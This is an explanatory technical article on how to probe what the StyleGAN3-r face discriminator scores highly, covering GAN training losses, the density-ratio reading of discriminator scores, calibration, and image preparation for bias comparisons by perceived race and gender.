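# Probing what a GAN discriminator has learned to count as a face

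## The discriminator and the face model under study

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator gives an image a single number, its score. Training adjusts the discriminator to give higher scores to photographs from the collection and lower scores to the generator's images, and it adjusts the generator to produce images that score higher. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed the scheme in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police who try to catch them.

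Most people who train a GAN want the images, so they keep the generator and discard the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, points out that what either network has learned can also serve other tasks. A researcher can probe a trained discriminator by feeding it chosen photographs and comparing the scores to find out which faces and image properties raise or lower them.

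### How the two networks train

Each round of training has two halves. In the first, the training program runs a batch of random vectors through the generator and draws an equal number of photographs from the training set. The discriminator scores both batches, and the program adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise the photographs' scores and lower the generated images' scores. In the second half, the program draws fresh random vectors, holds the discriminator fixed, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator updates for each generator update, but used one in their experiments. They note that training the discriminator to completion every round would take too much computation and, with a finite dataset, would make it overfit, which means fitting the quirks of particular photographs.

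The generator never receives a photograph, so it learns about faces only through the discriminator's score. Working backwards from that score, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter it, and then how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would alter those pixels. Both networks must therefore be differentiable, that is, smooth enough for these rates of change to exist. A discriminator that gave higher scores to tilted heads, for example, would push the generator towards producing them, whether or not the photographs justified it.

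Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single formula, the minimax objective:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]}_{\text{photographs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]}_{\text{generated images}}$$

Here x is an image from the training data, and z is the list of random numbers, also called the latent vector. G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z. D(x) is the discriminator's output, expressed as the probability that x came from the training data. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all values of the variable written beside it, and log is the natural logarithm. Training the discriminator raises V, while training the generator lowers it. The generator can affect only the second term, so it lowers V by making images for which D(G(z)) is large.

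A discriminator that returns 0.9 for every photograph and 0.1 for every generated image gives V = 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. One that returns 0.5 for everything gives about −1.39. So V is close to zero when the discriminator separates the two kinds of image well, and it falls as the generator improves.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out a practical defect in their own formula. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The term log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat, so the generator has very little slope to follow. They proposed training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same aim but a steep slope where the generator is doing badly.

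The size of the difference is easiest to work out with the raw score s(x), the number that the discriminator returns before it is converted to a probability by D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and a score of −5 to about 0.007. At a score of −5, the slope of the original generator term with respect to the score has a size of 0.007, and the slope of the replacement has a size of 0.993, which is roughly 150 times as steep.

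The replacement is known as the non-saturating logistic loss, and the StyleGAN face models use it. In terms of the raw score, training minimises one loss for the discriminator and another for the generator:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{-s(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1+e^{s(G(z))})\big] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert\nabla_x s(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1+e^{-s(G(z))})\big]$$

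L_D is the discriminator's loss and L_G the generator's; x is again a training photograph, and z, G and s keep their earlier meanings. The first two terms of L_D are the minimax objective with its sign reversed. The third, called R1 regularisation, penalises scores that jump when a few pixels of a training photograph change slightly. In it, ∇ₓs(x) is the list of slopes of the score with respect to every pixel, the double bars with the exponent give the sum of their squares, and the constant γ sets the weight of the penalty. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced StyleGAN, adopted this combination for faces with γ = 10.

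### StyleGAN3-r

StyleGAN is a series of image generators from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second version, StyleGAN2, which redesigned both the generator and the discriminator. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third, StyleGAN3, which addresses a fault that is easiest to notice in video. When a StyleGAN2 face turns, fine detail such as hair and skin texture tends to stay at the same pixel positions while the head moves. The new generator makes detail move with the surface it belongs to. One variant handles shifts of position, and the other, StyleGAN3-r, also handles rotation. The main published case study probes the discriminator of StyleGAN3-r.

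StyleGAN3-r's faces are about as good as StyleGAN2's by the usual measure, Fréchet inception distance. It compares statistics of generated images with those of the training set, and lower is better. On the standard face photographs, StyleGAN3-r reaches 3.07, against 2.70 for StyleGAN2.

In the 2021 paper, Karras and colleagues did all of this work on the generator and left the discriminator as it was in StyleGAN2. A probe of StyleGAN3-r's discriminator is therefore a probe of the older design, trained against a newer generator. They did make one small change to the discriminator's training, which was to blur every image it received at the very start. The blur began at 10 pixels and faded to nothing over the first 200,000 images. Without it, training sometimes collapsed because the discriminator could tell real images from generated ones early on by fine detail alone.

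The discriminator is a convolutional network that takes a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer converts those three numbers into a longer list of features at each position. Eight blocks then process the resulting grid in sequence. Each block applies convolutions, small filters that slide across the grid and respond to local patterns, and then halves the grid's width and height. After the eighth block, the grid is 4 positions a side, and each position draws on a large part of the image. The last layers combine the remaining features into one number, the score.

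The blocks are "residual", meaning that each adds its result to a shrunken copy of its input, which gives information a short route through the network. The StyleGAN2 paper compared this design with two alternatives. With the generator that Karras and colleagues eventually chose, the residual discriminator gave a distance of 3.31 on faces, against 3.77 and 4.33 for the others. Karras and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a discriminator is structured much like an image classifier and residual blocks were already known to help classifiers. The final discriminator has about 29 million parameters, nearly twice the 15.8 million in StyleGAN3-r's generator.

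The minibatch standard deviation layer, near the end of the discriminator, measures how much the images in the current batch differ from one another and adds the result to the features. In training, this is meant to expose a generator that keeps producing the same picture. It also means that a photograph's score can depend somewhat on the other images in its batch.

The 2021 paper also contains an early hint that this discriminator has its own biases. In the generated faces, the teeth do not move correctly when the head turns, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives higher scores when the front teeth sit at certain pixel positions. This is plausible because they had removed the generator's dependence on pixel positions but made no similar change to the discriminator.

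NVIDIA released the discriminator along with the generator, so anyone can repeat a probe of this model. Ecosyste.ms' *Official PyTorch implementation of StyleGAN3*, an indexed copy of NVIDIA's documentation, lists the trained models, and stylegan3-r-ffhq-1024x1024.pkl is the one that fits the case study. Each file holds three networks: the discriminator, the generator from the same moment in training, and a second generator whose parameters are a running average over several training steps. The discriminator trained against the first generator, but the documentation's example makes images with the averaged one, so the faces people usually look at come from a slightly different network.

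### The training photographs

StyleGAN3-r was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels that Karras, Laine and Aila published with the first StyleGAN. They collected the pictures from Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website", as they put it, and kept only those under permissive licences. Software found, aligned and cropped the face in each picture. Automatic filters then removed some pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk helped remove the occasional statue, painting or photograph of a photograph. Karras and colleagues describe FFHQ as far more varied in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ, an earlier set of high-resolution faces, with much better coverage of glasses and hats.

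The FFHQ cropping procedure centres each face and rotates the picture to level it. Where the crop runs past the edge of the original photograph, the procedure can fill the gap with mirrored content. The 2021 paper describes these steps and introduces an alternative version of the set without them. During training, the StyleGAN2 team also added a left-right mirror image of every photograph, which doubled the count to 140,000. Almost all the real photographs used to train a discriminator on FFHQ therefore show centred, upright faces.

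It is harder to establish who is in the photographs, partly because race cannot be determined from an image. Researchers in this area work with perceived race, the racial category that human raters assign to a face. This is a social judgement, not a measure of biology or of how the person identifies. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues state that they measure the perceived race of an image and not a person's actual race, which visual features cannot determine. They also considered using skin colour instead but decided against it, in part because earlier work had found that skin colour alone does not separate the categories people use.

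Their count is the best available for FFHQ. They drew 1,000 photographs at random and had Mechanical Turk workers label each face as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. The workers labeled 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The sampling error on the 4% is about 1.2 percentage points in either direction, so the full set probably contains between 2,000 and 3,600 faces that raters would label Black.

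The labels themselves contain some error. To test the procedure, Maluleke and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images from FairFace, a face dataset that already had race labels, and the new labels matched the old ones 76% of the time. Black and white were the two categories that raters confused least, which suggests that the 4% and 69% figures are more reliable. The remaining 27% combines East Asian, South Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern and other faces, so we can't tell from it how many Asian faces the discriminator trained on.

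There is much less evidence about gender in FFHQ. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) describe the training set as primarily faces of white women, but they give no count, and Maluleke and colleagues had their workers label only race. The description may well be right in the weak sense that white women are the largest group. If white faces make up 69% of the set, this is true as long as white women outnumber white men. But for white women to be a majority of FFHQ, nearly three quarters of the white faces would have to be women's, and neither paper offers evidence of that. Arguments that depend on FFHQ's gender balance therefore deserve some caution.

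### The question

An uneven training set makes it tempting to assume that the discriminator's preferences simply copy the proportions in the data. They might, but the proportions are facts about photographs, and what a network has made of them is a separate matter that someone has to measure. A latent bias is a systematic preference inside a network that its outputs need not show. In a GAN the outputs are the generated faces, and the preference in question sits in the discriminator, which most users never run. (The word "latent" here just means hidden, and has nothing to do with the latent vector z.)

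Grissom and colleagues ask, "what does the model consider a human face?" The word "consider" is loose, since the discriminator learned only to separate FFHQ photographs from the generator's images. Strictly speaking, its score reflects how common an image is in the first source relative to the second. But it is still possible to test which images get high or low scores, and whether the differences follow perceived race, gender, hair length, brightness or colour. To do this, they scored the FFHQ photographs and then a new set of faces from Google Image Search that human raters had labelled.

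## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator that had learned its task perfectly would output the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how common an image is among the training photographs divided by how common it is among the generator's images. This differs from how much the image looks like a face. Late in training, almost every image from either source shows a face, so the discriminator gets little training in telling faces from anything else.

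### The score of an ideal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminator for a generator that stays fixed. They first rewrote the minimax objective as a sum over all possible images:

$$V(D,G)=\int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

Here p_data(x) is the density of the training photographs at x, and p_g(x) is the density of the generator's images at x. Density measures how thickly images cluster around x. Counting exact copies of x would be useless, because two pictures with a million pixels each almost never match exactly.

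An ideal discriminator can return a different value for every image, so V is largest when the expression in brackets is as large as possible at each image separately. At a single image, write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for the discriminator's output. The expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has the slope a/y − b/(1 − y). This slope is positive when y is small, negative when y is large, and zero at y = a/(a + b). The best output is therefore

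$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

The raw score follows from D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rearranges to s = log(D/(1 − D)). Substituting D* gives

$$s^*(x)=\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as common among the photographs as in the generator's output gets a probability of 0.75 and a score of 1.10. If it is three times as common in the output, the probability is 0.25 and the score is −1.10. These values apply when the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of photographs and generated images, as it is in GAN training. An unequal mix would add the same constant to every score.

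A high score means that the generator makes too few images like the one scored. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to GANs, likewise explains that the generator's density is too low where the discriminator's output is large.

If a generator matched the training photographs exactly, an ideal discriminator would score every image 0, even if some groups were much rarer than others in the photographs. If 96% of the training faces were white and 96% of the generated faces were too, with the same variety, the discriminator would not score either group higher. Predicting which groups an ideal discriminator scores higher therefore requires knowing their proportions in the generator's output as well as in the training data. For example, pink hair is rare in FFHQ, but a discriminator that gives it high scores may be working correctly, because pink hair may be even rarer among the generated faces.

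*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) calls training a classifier to separate observed from generated data the most popular way to estimate a density ratio, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same result to text. Ding, Wang and Welch (2019) point out in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* that the result does not hold for GANs trained with certain other losses, such as the Wasserstein loss. It does apply to the logistic loss, which StyleGAN3-r uses, although the R1 penalty complicates this.

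### The average score of a group

Probes usually compare groups of faces, so it helps to know the average score an ideal discriminator would give a group. The answer below is derived from the optimal-discriminator result and is not a published finding.

Suppose that every image belongs to exactly one group and that the image itself determines which. Let d_a be group a's share of the training photographs and g_a its share of the generator's output. For an image in the group, p_data(x) equals d_a times p_data(x|a), the density among that group's photographs alone. In the same way, p_g(x) equals g_a times p_g(x|a). The score then splits into two parts:

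$$s^*(x)=\log\frac{d_a}{g_a}+\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x|a)}{p_g(x|a)}$$

The first part is the same for the whole group. Averaging the second over the group's real photographs gives a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{mean score of real images in } a=\log\frac{d_a}{g_a}+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot|a)\,\|\,p_g(\cdot|a)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average, over examples drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how much more common each example is in the first than in the second. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose half of a group's real faces smile but a quarter of its generated faces do, and nothing else differs. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.75), or about 0.14. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.13, so the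 order matters.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the photographs but only 5% of the generated faces, with a divergence of 0.3 between its real and generated faces. An ideal discriminator would give its real photographs an average score of log(0.10/0.05) + 0.3, or about 0.99. The other faces make up 90% of the photographs and 95% of the generated faces. If the generator draws them more accurately, with a divergence of 0.1, their real photographs would average log(0.90/0.95) + 0.1, or about 0.05. The neglected group would therefore score much higher.

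A group can thus have a high average because the generator makes too few of its members or because it draws them badly, for instance with too narrow a range of hairstyles. Since the divergence is never below zero, the average can be negative only if the generator makes too many members of the group. An average of −1 would require the group to be at least 2.7 times as common in the output as in the photographs.

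The formula applies to photographs from the same source as the training set. For faces from elsewhere, such as an image search, the second part of the score can average below zero, and the limit no longer holds.

### Evidence from images that generators neglect

Trained discriminators do show some of this behaviour. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) used discriminator scores to find training images that a generator was underrepresenting, then trained the networks on those images more often. They recorded the raw score, which they call the log-density-ratio estimate (LDR), for every training image many times during training. LDRM is the mean of an image's recorded scores, and LDRV is their variance.

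The clearest test of LDRM used 10,000 points in a plane, arranged in 25 equal clusters. GANs often fail to reproduce some of the clusters in such data. Lee and colleagues trained a small GAN, drew 10,000 points from its generator, and counted how many fell close to each cluster's centre. The clusters that the generator produced rarely or never tended to have the highest LDRM, so someone could have identified them from the discriminator's scores on the original points alone.

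For images, Lee and colleagues combined the two statistics into a discrepancy score, LDRM + k√LDRV, where the constant k sets the weight of the fluctuations. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with an older GAN called SNGAN. They then measured Partial FID, their name for the Fréchet inception distance between the generated images and only part of the training set. Partial FID was 94.64 for the 5,000 training images with the highest discrepancy scores and 22.43 for the 5,000 with the lowest. The generator had failed to imitate the high-scoring images, many of which had unusual shapes or backgrounds.

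The celebrity photographs in CelebA come with attribute labels, so Lee and colleagues could compare photographs with and without each of seven rare attributes. They also trained classifiers to estimate how often each attribute appeared among the generated faces.

| Attribute | Share of photographs | Share of generated faces | Discrepancy score with it | Discrepancy score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
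| Hat | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.651 | 2.164 |
| Baldness | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.938 | 2.221 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2.783 | 2.200 |
| Moustache | 4.2% | 0.2% | 2.699 | 2.218 |
| Double chin | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2.525 | 2.224 |
| Grey hair | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.450 | 2.228 |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 0.3% | 2.240 | 2.238 |

All seven attributes were rarer in the output than in the photographs, and six of them clearly raised the discrepancy score, which is the direction the theory predicts. The sizes of the effects fit the theory much less well. Pale skin was about 12 times as common in the photographs as in the output, which should give pale faces an ideal average score of at least 2.5, yet it made almost no difference to the score. Hats had the largest effect, although they were only about twice as common in the photographs.

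Part of the mismatch may come from the classifiers. Lee and colleagues kept attributes for which a classifier was more than 95% accurate, but only 4.3% of faces have pale skin, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would pass. Such a classifier would also pass for every other attribute in the table except eyeglasses. The classifiers may therefore have missed many generated faces that had these attributes.

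The discrepancy score is also a poor substitute for the plain score. For CelebA, Lee and colleagues set k to 5, which gave fluctuation a heavy weight. Faces without hats had an average LDRV of 0.177, and five times the square root of that is 2.10, nearly all of their discrepancy score of 2.164. So the table mainly shows that scores fluctuate more for photographs with rare attributes, and is weaker evidence that those photographs score higher on average.

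The fluctuation itself matters for probing. In a set of handwritten digits that were 90% red and 10% green, the average LDRV was 0.077 for the red digits and 0.186 for the green ones. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by treating the discriminator's last layer as a weighted sum of features. A rare feature's weight can drift more than a common feature's because fewer examples constrain it.

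Lee and colleagues also tracked individual CIFAR-10 images between training steps 30,000 and 40,000. Both the scores and the ranking of the images kept changing, and they conclude that the scores at any one step are too unstable to rely on. A probe of a released discriminator can only use scores from one step. Averaging over many photographs cancels fluctuations that are independent from image to image, but not a drift that affects a whole group. The digit result suggests that such a drift is a greater risk for a small group like the Black faces in FFHQ, which make up about 4% of the set.

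### Why trained discriminators depart from the ideal

The optimal-discriminator result assumes that the generator stays fixed while the discriminator is trained to its optimum. In practice, training alternates between the two, and Goodfellow and colleagues expect the discriminator to stay near its optimum only if the generator changes slowly enough. The discriminator also has a limited number of parameters, so it can't score each image independently. Lowering the score of one dark photograph will usually lower the scores of others that share its features.

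A finite training set also invites overfitting. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, note that in the extreme case a discriminator would accept the exact training photographs and reject everything else. Real training stops well short of this, but milder overfitting is common. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), which adapted StyleGAN2 to small datasets, compares the scores of training photographs with those of photographs held back from training. As overfitting sets in, the held-back photographs score more and more like generated images. One way to express this is the ratio

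$$r_v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{held back}}]}{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{generated}}]}$$

where each term is the average score of one kind of image. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, gives the scale: 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting. If training photographs average 1, generated images −1 and held-back photographs 0.5, the ratio is 0.25. New photographs can therefore score lower than FFHQ photographs simply because the discriminator did not train on them.

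R1 regularisation also moves the score away from the log density ratio, because it tends to make the score change more gradually between similar pictures than the true ratio does. This may do more good than harm. Azadi and colleagues speculate that a regularised discriminator ends up further from the theoretical optimum but less tied to the particular photographs in its training set.

Even if a discriminator orders images correctly, its numbers may be wrong. A discriminator is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 really are photographs. Turner, Hung and colleagues (2019), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, needed good calibration because their method uses density ratios to choose among a generator's images. They tested for it with images that neither network had trained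 on:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i \big(y_i-D(x_i)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i D(x_i)\,(1-D(x_i))}}$$

In this formula, y_i is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. For a calibrated discriminator and a large sample, Z should roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value above 2 or below −2 suggests poor calibration. For example, if 50 photographs all receive 0.8 and 50 generated images all receive 0.4, the probabilities add up to 60 although there are only 50 photographs, and Z is about −2.2.

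To correct the scores, Turner and colleagues held back some training photographs, 10% for example, and mixed them with an equal number of generated images. They then fitted a curve that converts each raw score into a better probability. The corrected scores improved their results in every experiment. With one GAN trained on CelebA, the Inception score, a measure of image quality in which higher is better, rose from 2.682 to 3.106.

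A correction like this keeps the images in the same order, apart from possible ties, but it can reverse a comparison of group averages. If two photographs in one group score 0 and 4, and two in another group both score 1.5, the first group has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the correction turns 4 into 2 and 1.5 into 1.2 and leaves 0 unchanged, the averages become 1 and 1.2, so the second group is now higher even though the order of the photographs is the same. Comparisons of medians or ranks are less prone to this reversal than comparisons of means.

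Calibration alone does not make a discriminator accurate. In *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019) point out that a classifier that guesses at random is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of real and generated images. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.25 for one that always returns 0.5. Both measures can miss an error confined to a small group, since a group that makes up 4% of the images has little influence on the total.

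Despite these faults, trained discriminators hold usable information about the density ratio. Azadi and colleagues kept or discarded each generated sample with a probability based on its estimated ratio. In a test with 25 clusters, this raised the share of generated points that fell close to a cluster from 70% to 90%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised one model's Inception score from 52.34 to 61.44. That model's discriminator had been trained with a hinge loss, for which the score is not a log density ratio, so they first added a layer and trained it on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images.

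Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves the discriminator undefined wherever both densities are zero, so it offers no guidance for images unlike either source, though a real network will still give them a score. Near the edge of the training data, the ratio of real to generated density can also mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that this ratio becomes enormous where the generator makes almost nothing, even if real images of that kind are very rare. An oddly cropped photograph from the web could receive an extreme score for either reason.

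### Two readings of a low score

Grissom and colleagues call StyleGAN3-r's scores "realness" and take a higher score to mean that an image is more likely to be a face. On this reading, a low score reflects some property of the image, such as darkness, that lowers the score whether the image came from a camera or from the generator. The density ratio suggests a different reading, in which a low score reflects a comparison with the generator, which already makes plenty of images like this one.

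The choice of reading affects which results are surprising. Grissom and colleagues expected lower scores for darker skin partly because StyleGAN's most common output is a white woman's face. But if the generator produces a higher proportion of white women than FFHQ contains, an ideal discriminator should give white women lower scores. They were also surprised that white men's scores peaked higher than women's. The comparison reading easily explains this if the generator overproduces women, but they did not measure whether it does.

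The comparison reading is harder to reconcile with the results on race. Grissom and colleagues found that Black faces tended to score low, so on this reading the generator should make too many of them. The available evidence suggests it makes too few. Lee and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on a smaller version of FFHQ and used an automatic classifier to estimate racial categories. It labelled 4.80% of the photographs Black but only 3.00% of the generated faces. With those shares, an ideal discriminator would give real Black faces an average score of at least log(4.80/3.00), or 0.47. By their measure, the generator covered about 27% of the variety among Black faces, the same as for the whole dataset, so there is no sign that a difference in divergence would bring Black faces' average score below that of other faces.

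This favours the first reading, but it involves a different model, smaller images and a classifier whose errors on generated faces are unknown. Grissom and colleagues themselves cite Maluleke and colleagues as evidence that racial imbalances in generated faces reflect those in the training data. If each group's share of the generated faces closely matches its share of the training data, then under the comparison reading, scores should differ little between groups except where the generator draws some groups better than others.

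A direct test would score generated images with the same attributes as the photographs. The group formula has a counterpart for generated images, also a derivation and not a published result:

$$\text{mean score of generated images in } a=\log\frac{d_a}{g_a}-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_g(\cdot|a)\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}(\cdot|a)\big)$$

Over the group's generated images, the divergence lowers the average score instead of raising it. For an ideal discriminator, log(d_a/g_a) must therefore lie between the average for the group's generated images and the average for its photographs. Suppose a group's photographs average −1 and its generated faces −1.5. If the group makes up 4% of the photographs and 15% of the output, log(0.04/0.15) is −1.32, which lies between the two averages and is consistent with the comparison reading. If the group makes up 4% of both, the logarithm is 0, which is above both averages.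 A density ratio can't explain scores that low, so the discriminator must be penalising something about the images themselves.

The scores alone would not be enough to answer the question, because a group that the generator overproduces should score low in both its real and its generated images. Someone also has to label a large sample of generated faces by group and count how many fall in each. The sample should come from the generator that trained alongside the discriminator, with truncation turned off, because truncation restricts samples to those near the generator's average output.

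This version of the test needs calibrated scores, but StyleGAN3-r was trained on all of FFHQ, which leaves no held-out photographs for calibration. Comparing scores across groups avoids part of the problem because a constant error cancels. If each of two groups makes up the same share of the generated images as it does of the photographs, an ideal discriminator should give real photographs of either group a higher average score than generated images of the other. Real Black faces should then score higher on average than generated white faces. If they scored lower, the comparison reading would fail for that model. Grissom and colleagues scored only photographs, but NVIDIA's release includes the generator needed to run the test.

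## Preparing photographs and obtaining comparable scores

Getting a score from a discriminator takes a few lines of code, but making scores comparable takes more care. If cropping, file quality or batch order correlates with race or gender, its effect on the scores will look like a preference for one group. The procedure below is for StyleGAN3-r, and most of it also applies to other StyleGAN discriminators.

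```
D = load("stylegan3-r-ffhq-1024x1024.pkl")["D"]

for each photograph:
    face = align and crop it as FFHQ does
    face = resize to 1024 x 1024, same filter for all
    x    = face / 127.5 - 1          # RGB, 0..255 becomes -1..+1

repeat 10 times:
    shuffle all x, ignoring group labels
    for each batch of 4:
        scores = D(batch, None)
        save file name, repeat number and raw score

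average each photograph's 10 scores
```

The second argument of D is for class labels. This model doesn't use labels, so the call passes None. *Discriminator Synthesis* (2021), a paper on making images with trained discriminators, does the same for models without labels. D returns a raw score. It is best to save the raw score, because converting it to a probability squeezes high scores together. For example, 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998.

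The hardware can also slightly change the scores. In *networks_stylegan2.py*, a public copy of NVIDIA's discriminator code, the four highest-resolution blocks use 16-bit numbers on a GPU but 32-bit numbers on a CPU. Scoring every photograph on the same machine, or forcing 32-bit arithmetic throughout, removes this difference.

### Cropping and alignment

The discriminator's score depends on where things are in the picture, because the second-to-last layer has separate weights for each of the 16 positions in the final grid. Moving a mouth from one position to another can therefore change the score even though the face is the same.

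Training did little to make StyleGAN3-r's discriminator tolerant of such shifts. Adaptive discriminator augmentation, an NVIDIA technique, randomly shifts, rotates and recolours the images a discriminator receives, but Karras and colleagues turned it off for FFHQ and added only mirror images.

New photographs should go through FFHQ's alignment procedure, which uses facial landmarks to set the position, angle and size of the crop. A tighter crop, like the face-only one Grissom and colleagues used for their Google images, makes the face larger than it was in training and cuts away hair and background. Cutting away hair would affect photographs of long-haired people most, so a comparison of long and short hair could partly measure the effect of the crop.

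Applying the same procedure to every photograph can still treat groups differently. If the landmark software makes more mistakes on dark photographs, the misaligned crops will mostly be of darker-skinned people. Someone should look through the crops and count the failures in each group, and should check the padding too. FFHQ's procedure can fill a gap at the edge with mirrored content, whereas many image tools fill it with black, which makes the picture darker on average. If one group's photographs are more tightly framed, its crops will contain more of this black padding.

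An alternative is a discriminator trained on less regular crops. For the unaligned version of FFHQ, Karras and colleagues left heads at their natural tilt and shifted each crop at random, with a standard deviation of 20% of its width (about 205 pixels in a 1024-pixel-wide image). NVIDIA also released a StyleGAN3-r model for this dataset, and its discriminator should be less sensitive to the face's position.

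Comparing the scores of mirror images is an easy way to check the whole procedure. Each FFHQ photograph was as common in training as its mirror image, so the discriminator should give the two nearly the same score. The typical difference between them shows how much a score can vary for reasons unrelated to who is in the picture.

### Resizing and compression

The discriminator accepts only images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and a face in a web photograph is often much smaller. Enlarging a 256-pixel face to fit spreads each original pixel over 16 new ones without adding real detail, so the skin and hair look smoother than in a typical FFHQ photograph. A discriminator can use fine detail to tell real images from generated ones, which is why the StyleGAN3 team had to blur the discriminator's input at the start of training.

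Shrinking an image can also leave traces. Karras and colleagues found this with AFHQ, a set of animal faces whose makers had shrunk the pictures with poor filters. The filters left jagged edges that the new generators had difficulty reproducing, and training had trouble converging. The team rebuilt the set from the original pictures with Lanczos resampling, a better filter. A discriminator can use anything in real photographs that a generator can't copy, so a probe should use the same good filter for every image.

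Compression is another difference between web photographs and the training images. The training program reads uncompressed PNG files, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of NVIDIA's documentation. Most web photographs are JPEGs, which discard fine detail and can leave faint edges around blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Saving a JPEG as a PNG doesn't restore the detail.

Neither Karras and colleagues nor Grissom and colleagues measured how much compression or enlargement changes a score, and the score may not always fall. Anyone with FFHQ can measure this by shrinking some of its photographs to the size of the web images, compressing them to match, enlarging them again and comparing the scores before and after. The R1 penalty gives some reason to hope that small changes to an image have little effect on its score. The penalty's weight γ was 32.8 for StyleGAN3-r on FFHQ, more than three times the 10 used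 for the first StyleGAN. But the penalty is applied only at the training photographs, so it doesn't guarantee stable scores for images from elsewhere.

An image search may return smaller or more heavily compressed files for some groups than for others, which could bias a comparison between groups. Shrinking every face to the size of the smallest before enlarging them all makes the loss of detail more equal, but also makes the whole set less like FFHQ. Using one of NVIDIA's discriminators for 256-pixel faces avoids the enlargement.

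### Pixel values and colour order

Image files usually store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, while StyleGAN networks use a range from −1 for black to +1 for white. Many programs rescale images to a range from 0 to 1 instead. The discriminator will process such an image without an error, but it will in effect receive a lighter picture, in which a pixel value v becomes 127.5 + v/2. A dark value of 40 becomes 147.5, and a light value of 200 becomes 227.5. Dark photographs therefore change far more than light ones, which is a serious fault in a comparison of skin tones.

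The colour channels can also be in the wrong order without anyone noticing. The toolkit MMagic includes its own version of the StyleGAN2 discriminator, which, according to the documentation, takes the channels in the order blue, green, red, while the original takes red, green, blue. Mixing up the two orders swaps red with blue. Grissom and colleagues report that redder images score higher, so this mistake could change the main result of a study like theirs.

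### The other images in the batch

The minibatch standard deviation layer, which lets the rest of a batch affect a photograph's score, grew out of an idea in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). In that paper, the discriminator still classified each image individually, but it learned to compare the image with others in the batch, using them as "side information". *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) replaced the learned comparison with a simple calculation, which the StyleGAN discriminators also use.

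The layer divides a batch into small groups and calculates one number for each:

$$m=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{ik}-\bar f_k\big)^2+10^{-8}}$$

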